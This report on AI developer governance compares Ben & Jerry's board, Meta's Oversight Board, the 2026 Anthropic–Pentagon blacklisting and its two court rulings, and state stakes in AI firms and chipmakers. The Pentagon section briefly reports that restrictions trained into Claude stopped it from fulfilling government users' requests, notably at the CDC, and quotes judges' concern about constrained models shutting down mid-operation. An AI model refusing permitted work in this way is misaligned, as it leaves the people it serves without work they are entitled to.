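Unilever, a maker of food and household goods, bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It agreed to an independent board that would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever owned the whole business, so the board's authority came from the merger agreement.

The arrangement held for about two decades, until Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli rights to a local businessman who would keep selling it there. Ben & Jerry's sued its parent, arguing that the sale violated the merger agreement (Fortune, 2022). They settled that year, but Ben & Jerry's sued again in 2024. It accused Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza, and later of forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting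 the company's activism. Unilever denies both claims.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years in office, counting years already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. It told three more to complete training, accept new eligibility rules and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", or face removal (Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025)). By late January six of the eight directors had gone. The remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The independent directors had tried to appoint a former employee but say Magnum blocked the appointment (Look, in *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment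 of New Director*).

Magnum says it was bringing the board's rules into line with those of the rest of its business, and nine years is a fairly common limit for independent directors. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has also called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal, who had been on the board since 2008, is suing for defamation. If Magnum's account is true, the case shows that an independent board may leave nobody able to remove a bad chair. But a limit that counted only future years would have dealt with long tenure without emptying the board.

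In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the lawsuit. He ruled that under the merger agreement neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation can sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and some claims over missed payments survive.

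The board's fate depended on who could change the rules and who could sue, two of the five questions. The merger agreement gave the board a mission to protect, but Magnum controlled the company that could enforce the agreement. DeepMind's safety agreement with Google had the same weakness. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are better protected, because their voting rights do not depend on a promise from a parent company.

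The Ben & Jerry's Foundation also depends on the brand's owner, Magnum, for money. In July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk because Magnum had cut off its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing funding (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Co-founder Ben Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand.

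After 2000 Ben & Jerry's had one rich owner, so it did not have to look for outside investors. An AI developer that ran out of money might have to sell itself to such an owner, as DeepMind did. Its founders could negotiate promises like those Ben & Jerry's got before the sale, but they would be wise to ask who could sue the buyer twenty-five years later.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, hear appeals over posts that Facebook and Instagram have removed or left up. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking back money it has already given. It paid $130 million into the trust and promised another $150 million in 2022.

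Meta must obey its Oversight Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations. The board can still embarrass the company into explaining itself. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that Meta's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension, and Meta then set a term of two years. The board also depends on Meta for information, and later that year it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users' posts special treatment.

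In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, and the company loosened its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people. Meta's Oversight Board could not block these changes. In April it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and asked the company to assess their effect on human rights. It also ordered Meta to remove three posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain. That order was binding, but Meta could keep the new policy, which applied to billions of other posts.

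Meta had always kept control of the rules, and that decided the outcome. Secure funding made its Oversight Board more independent, but only on the questions Meta allowed it to decide. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more power on paper, since it can halt the release of a model. Meta's record of obeying its board is weak evidence that a developer would accept such a decision, because removing a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a model could cost a developer billions of dollars.

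Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta also has little need for outside capital. The $280 million it committed to the board was less than its average daily revenue in 2022. Other shareholders could not have forced the January 2025 changes on Zuckerberg, who was free to give the board a say over policy and chose not to.

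## The state as customer: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The US government owns no part of Anthropic and elects none of its directors. But on 24 February 2026 it gave the company three days to change its terms of sale or lose its business with the military, every other federal agency and any company affiliated with the Pentagon. The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, was a fairly small customer, but a government has powers over a supplier that other customers don't.

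### How a government gains power over a company it does not own

A government that wants influence over a developer can buy shares in it, but one cheaper way is to be a customer the company can't do without. Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles, gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government. By contrast, Anthropic's main Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than 1 percent of the company's 2026 revenue.

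Companies that handle secret material also need a clearance, as do the employees who work on it. The government can revoke a clearance, and judges have rarely questioned the security judgement behind such decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988. The best-known person to lose a clearance is Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his in 1954, after he argued against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

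Blacklisting is harsher, because a blacklisted company can lose far more than its government contracts. Other customers who work for the government may drop it too. The usual procedure, debarment, is for contractors that commit fraud or perform badly, and it gives them notice and a chance to respond. Two newer laws let officials exclude an information technology supplier if they see a risk of sabotage.

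The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, goes furthest. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and wilful refusal is a crime. In 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

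No court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to sell a model without its usual restrictions, or to retrain one so that it stops refusing requests. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. The government would probably have answered that the rule covers terms like price and payment.

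### From the July 2025 contract to the ultimatum

The two sides agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The $200 million agreement followed in July 2025, and OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar awards that summer.

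Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model already running on military systems.

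In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons alone and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

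Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found it hard to take both threats seriously, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

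Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred an airline with a contract to fly soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

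The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about staying. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Michael, who had just called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memo, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

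### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The laws are separate authorities, as Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington, and the company had to challenge its designation under each in a separate court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | Pentagon national security systems | Federal agencies' information technology |
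| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The two courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. Agencies outside the Pentagon began to restore access, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

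In the final ruling in August, Lin reviewed the government's evidence, most of which was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, which went undisputed. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found that nothing in the record suggested the company planned to do so, and that the Pentagon tests every model before using it.

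The government's remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic, which Michael had blamed in his memo partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused a law about adversaries. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would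 work when needed. On free speech, it held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Law & Crime reports that she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

The different wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement, since Anthropic is clearly "any person" but only doubtfully "an adversary". But the second law still refers to a risk that someone may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. A supplier that tells its customer in advance what it won't allow fits that description poorly. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary, while Congress's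 own words describe a different kind of threat.

The courts also read the facts differently. In Lin's account, the dispute over the overseas operation consisted of a remark by one Anthropic executive to another contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he had no objection to how it used Claude. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

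The majority has the stronger argument on one point. Hegseth's ultimatum made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted his terms, which suggests that the refusal mattered at least as much as the publicity. Lin answered that the government had conceded that signing would not have removed the supposed risk, because Anthropic could still have tampered with the next model. A contract dispute can't explain why Trump also barred Anthropic from agencies that have nothing to do with war.

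On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take it up, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

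Civilian agencies are allowed to use Claude, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Some contractors may go further as a precaution. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Yet by the time of Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to press reports.

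### What OpenAI and xAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. It said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against leaving high-stakes decisions about people to automated systems. But the contract language it published allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules.

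OpenAI strengthened the terms on surveillance a few days later, after protests from the public and its own staff. The new text rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from brokers. OpenAI also said agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its models under this contract without a further amendment. Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

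OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run in the cloud, not on weapons or other military devices, it keeps its own safety systems, and employees with clearances can follow how the Pentagon uses the models. It also says the contract refers to the law as it stood at signing, so a later administration could not loosen the limits by rewriting a directive. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo, though he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. Outsiders have seen only extracts of the contract, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's safety committee reviewed it.

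If OpenAI decided that the Pentagon was breaking their agreement and OpenAI's safety systems started refusing requests, those refusals could be grounds for excluding OpenAI too under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling gives the Pentagon a possible case against any of them. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about how much now counts as a supply chain risk. Perhaps for this reason, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

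xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, and it has announced no limits of its own. Google agreed to much the same standard in April. The Pentagon therefore had three other suppliers within about two months.

### The case for leaving military decisions to elected governments

Americans can vote a president out, and Congress can cut the military's budget or summon the defence secretary, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out Amodei. If he and a few colleagues may decide which lawful operations an army can carry out, they have a share of public power that no voter gave them. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier they distrust having the same right. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.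 He may have been right about the danger of escalation, but he was a businessman making a decision about a war.

Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon telephoned for permission when it needed them, which is unworkable in battle. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". If the Pentagon can't inspect what a developer has trained into a model, it has to trust the developer.

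Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, states the position moderately, saying that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the military should not have to rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon also said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or let weapons operate without human involvement. On that view, Anthropic's clauses prevented nothing the Pentagon wanted to do and only gave a company a say in interpreting the law.

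### The case for a supplier that can refuse

The word "lawful" protects people less than it appears to, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what it covers, often in secret. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a court that met in private. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised this. The agency relied on telephone companies for the records, and one, Qwest, reportedly refused an early request. Its former chief executive later claimed, while defending himself against insider trading charges, that the government had withheld contracts in revenge. No court confirmed the claim.

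A supplier's refusal matters more as AI becomes more capable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI systems could replace the staff who might have refused an order. If that happens, the developer may be one of the few parties whose cooperation a president still needs.

Refusing to sell also gives a developer much less power than a veto would. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it soon had several. Hegseth threatened to do much more than switch suppliers. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to silence criticism of the president would violate the Constitution, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. If the government can ruin a company for refusing, a developer's charter, trust and board are of little use in the cases where the public might most want the developer to refuse.

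The two cases are easier to reconcile than they seem. A government should be free to reject a product it doesn't trust and buy from someone else, but it should not be able to destroy the seller's other business as punishment. Lin's ruling seems right on this point. Neither side offered much to the rest of the world. Anthropic's charter names humanity as its beneficiary, but its limit on surveillance covered only Americans, and its terms expressly allowed foreign intelligence work. Congress could pass limits that bind every supplier and every president, and those limits would have a democratic authority that a company's terms of service lack.

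Anthropic's refusal is also the best evidence so far against Lévesque's broad claim that developers choose money over their mission whenever the two conflict. The company knew of the threat when it refused, and later estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It may have expected refusing to win it some customers and help it keep some staff, but profit alone seems unlikely to explain the decision.

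### Defence contractors and the revolving door

Older military suppliers seldom defy the Pentagon in public, but they have other kinds of power over it. In February 2022 the Pentagon reported that the number of its aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies it hires directly for major systems, had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to 5. The Pentagon had helped cause this decline. At a dinner in 1993 a senior official told executives that shrinking budgets could not support them all, and a wave of mergers followed.

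A buyer with only five suppliers can't easily punish one of them. The Pentagon depends on Lockheed Martin to maintain the F-35 fighter partly because it never obtained all the technical data it would need to do the work itself. A military that built its planning around one developer's models could become just as dependent on that developer. Musk briefly used this kind of dependence as leverage in June 2025. When Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts, Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, NASA's only American way of taking crews to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and Trump did not cancel the contracts.

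People also move between the Pentagon and its contractors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 14 of the largest defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior and procurement officials of the Pentagon in 2019. By Carpenter and Moss's test, that does not prove capture, because a contractor could want former officials only for their knowledge of how the military works. In a 2008 study, the same office estimated that at least nine such people could have been working on contracts they had once overseen.

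One case does pass the test, because the intent, the action and the cost to the public are all on record. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a job at Boeing while handling the company's bid to supply tanker aircraft. She admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing, and a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison in 2004.

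AI developers have also started to exchange people with the military. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 the Army commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and the software company Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels. These links could bring either side's interests into the other's decisions. They may also give officials some of the expertise they badly need to judge AI products.

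The evidence suggests that which side captures the other depends on who has alternatives. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to replace it. If mergers or the cost of computing left one developer far ahead, the government would need that developer more than the developer needed it, and officials hoping for a job there would have less reason to be strict.

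### Laboratories that the government owns and contractors run

The United States designs its nuclear weapons under a different arrangement. The government owns the laboratories, pays for them and sets their tasks, while a contractor hires the staff and manages the work. If the contractor does badly, the government can replace it and keep nearly all the scientists. An AI developer's investors would have no role in such a laboratory.

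In 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to run Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that does much of the engineering for nuclear weapons. AT&T managed it until 1993 without profit or fee, so it had no direct financial reason to expand the work. But it did benefit when defence officials later opposed breaking up the company. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, whose subsidiary ran Sandia, and AT&T's president raised the conflict in his reply to Truman. A settlement in 1956 let the company keep the arm.

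Martin Marietta, which soon became part of Lockheed Martin, took over Sandia in 1993 and did receive a fee. In 2015 the Lockheed subsidiary that ran the laboratory paid about $4.8 million to settle allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for a no-bid extension of its contract. Fees can also help the government keep control. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste burst in an underground store after another laboratory, Los Alamos, had packed it wrongly. The government cut the Los Alamos operator's fee for that year by about 90 percent and later gave the contract to someone else.

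Removing the profit therefore takes away one way contractors can capture the state, but it does not restrain the state itself. A university was the contractor for Los Alamos, Oppenheimer's wartime laboratory, but this did not protect him when he gave unwelcome advice. If AI developers worked this way, no investor could hurry a model's release, but the managers would be even less able than Anthropic to refuse a president's request.

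Congress has at least made it harder to suppress the laboratories' technical advice. Every year the directors of Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore must each assess in writing whether the nuclear weapons in their care are safe and reliable. The energy and defence secretaries may add comments, but they must pass the directors' reports to the president unchanged.

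## The state as owner: nationalised, part-owned and party-supervised developers

The US government owns Sandia and Los Alamos outright, but a state can also have power over a company through a small stake or even a single share. The governments of the US, China, Abu Dhabi and Switzerland own or fund AI developers or their suppliers on very different terms. State ownership differs from ownership by citizens because officials hold the shares, and citizens can control those officials only through a parliament, court or auditor with the power to intervene.

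### The American stake in Intel, and offers from AI developers

On 22 August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to sell the US government 9.9 percent of its stock for $8.9 billion. According to Intel, $5.7 billion of this came from grants not yet paid out under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and the rest from a Pentagon programme. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business.

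The government's promise to be a passive shareholder in Intel makes it a very weak owner on paper. Its influence over the company comes mainly from other powers, which the promise does not limit. Two weeks before the share deal, when the government had no votes, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over investments in China. Tan visited the White House and kept his job. The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, also enforces export controls on chips.

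The government has more formal power at US Steel, where it paid nothing for its holding. In June 2025 it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company on condition that the government receive a golden share, which gives it the right to veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. That September the administration reportedly used the share to keep a plant in Illinois running. US Steel's charter gives these rights to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. A golden share in an AI developer could let a president stop the release of a model, or overrule a decision to withhold one.

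The US government has taken little ownership of AI companies so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to take a minority stake in SandboxAQ in connection with a $500 million award. SandboxAQ uses AI to look for new materials and is not a frontier developer. The shares have no votes, according to Skadden's *SandboxAQ Announces Agreement With US Department of Commerce* (2026).

OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company so that the public could share in its gains. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped other developers would do the same, but Tom's Hardware notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. Trump liked the general idea and told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", as quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026).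 By late August, the government had published no details.

The offer became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful systems. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. That may be unfair to Altman, who had been pitching government stakes privately for months, according to Fortune (2026). Whatever the motive, the government would own part of a developer while deciding whether its models are safe to release.

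This conflict of interest would be small financially. If a developer were worth $1 trillion and a delay cut its value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on a 5 percent stake, a tiny fraction of federal spending. The political conflict could be much larger. If millions of households held the shares in savings accounts, a president would have to explain to them why the government had lowered their value.

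It is also hard to check what the U.S. government does with the stakes it already has. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 deals across at least four agencies and found no official list of them. Only one of those agencies has clear authority from Congress to own shares. By July 2026 the Intel stake was worth $42 billion, but the gain appeared in no budget document. When the government bought into companies during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The government still lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors, but the public could find out about the loss.

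The new portfolio has no comparable supervisor. POGO, a watchdog group, points out that the inspectors general of several agencies involved, including Commerce and Defense, have been fired. In an August 2026 letter, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office to examine conflicts between the government's roles as investor and regulator in mining. Congress can still investigate and pass laws, but it didn't vote on most of these purchases. Axios expects that a deal with AI developers would need an act of Congress, which would at least give legislators a chance to set conditions.

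### Golden shares and party committees in China

China's government uses very small stakes to supervise companies. The Irish Times (2023) reports that in 2016 the media regulator advised state investors taking such stakes to demand at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000) for 1 percent of the main domestic unit of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot. KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* found the purchase in public records. The price valued the whole unit at about $31 million, so the state evidently wanted influence rather than a return.

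The state's stake in the ByteDance unit came with the right to name one of the unit's three directors. According to AsiaFundManagers, the state chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official, who has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over content. The law scholar Angela Zhang, quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, says such stakes have also brought vetoes over important decisions. China's regulators can already punish ByteDance and must approve its public chatbots. As a director, Wu can also hear about a plan and object before the company carries it out.

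The party also organises inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to allow one. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, its role is usually looser and includes tasks such as recruiting members and passing on policy. Its influence there probably depends a good deal on how much the founder needs the party's goodwill.

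DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), as The Information first reported. Most investors put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. According to The Decoder, only the state's AI investment fund bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights. Liang had told investors that research would come before short-term profit, and the state fund is the only outside investor that can vote against that plan.

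Beijing also controls who else may invest. In April 2026 its economic planners told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American capital without clearance, according to Fortune (2026). Among Chinese AI companies with both government and private venture funding, 71 percent got the government money first, according to a study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

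The party disciplines the officials who invest for it. In 2022 its inspectors began investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the main state fund for the chip industry. But citizens have no comparable way to check the party. China's courts are under the party's leadership, and the national legislature has never rejected a government bill. A state-appointed director might stop ByteDance from releasing a dangerous model, but he could also make it help censor the government's critics, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to intervene.

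### Developers funded by Abu Dhabi

In the United Arab Emirates, the ruling family of Abu Dhabi is involved at nearly every stage of AI development. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to a government research council. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state university, released K2 Think in 2025 with the AI company G42. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. None of these models has led the field, and K2 Think was built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

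Abu Dhabi has instead bought stakes in frontier developers. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an investment company that G42 founded with a state fund, and MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. MGX has little formal power over them, but their need for capital gives it some influence.

The Emirates' national assembly can only advise. The rulers appoint half its members and choose who may vote for the rest. The most effective outside check on G42 has come from the United States, because G42 needs American chips and the US government licenses their export. Under American pressure, G42 sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat, with security assurances to the US and Emirati governments. This check serves American interests, which may not match those of people living in the Emirates.

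### Apertus, a model from Swiss public universities

Switzerland's Apertus comes closest to a model that citizens can inspect. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, from more than 1,000 languages, leaving out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. They published the training methods and enough about the data for others to reconstruct it.

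The Swiss parliament sets the universities' budgets, the federal audit office can examine their spending, and the constitution protects academic freedom. A minister who disliked the model's answers would have trouble changing them quietly, because outside researchers can compare each version with the published training recipe.

But nobody has tested these protections on a system that a government badly wanted. Training the larger version of Apertus took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which was two and a half years older. Apertus is useful for research and for languages that companies neglect. A public laboratory at the frontier would need far more money from parliament. If its model could help build a weapon, its managers could not publish everything, which would remove much of what makes Apertus easy to check.

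### Proposals to nationalise frontier development

A bill before the US Congress would make the public half-owner of the largest AI companies. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time 50 percent tax on the companies' stock, payable in shares. Seven commissioners would vote those shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people". The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies like Google would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses.

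Sanders argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so a few owners should not keep all the gains or make all the decisions. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at mid-2026 valuations, and an annual payout of 5 percent would give each American a little over $1,000. Wilkins and Tucker also support public stakes, and in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) they reply that critics of such deals overlook the "civic dividends".

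The payments and the votes may conflict. If the companies paid no cash dividends, the fund would have to sell 5 percent of its shares each year to make the payments, reducing its stake from 50 percent to about 30 after ten years. The payments would also give voters a strong interest in high share prices. If the commissioners held back a product and AI stocks fell by a tenth, every American's cheque would shrink by about $100. Separating Google's AI business from its advertising would also end the steady funding that has let DeepMind avoid looking for investors.

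The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that commissioners with seats at every major developer could lead rivals to coordinate, which competition law normally forbids. The bill bans such coordination, but representatives with a common agenda might vote the same way at every company without discussing it. Some coordination might be good for safety, since developers say they cannot slow down alone. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. If humanity's knowledge built AI, as Sanders argues, people outside the United States would also seem to have a claim to a cheque or a vote, but he proposes them only for Americans.

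Others want a national project for security reasons. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of the most advanced work within a few years. He thought that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that a technology with such military power should be under an established chain of command.

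Critics doubt that such a project would make anyone safer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would see the project as a bid for permanent dominance and might sabotage its data centres. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and colleagues, tentatively concludes that merging American efforts would do more harm than good. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might speed up the race with China and would leave a single group with no domestic rival. The merged project's managers, like those of the nuclear laboratories, would also be less able than Anthropic to refuse a president.

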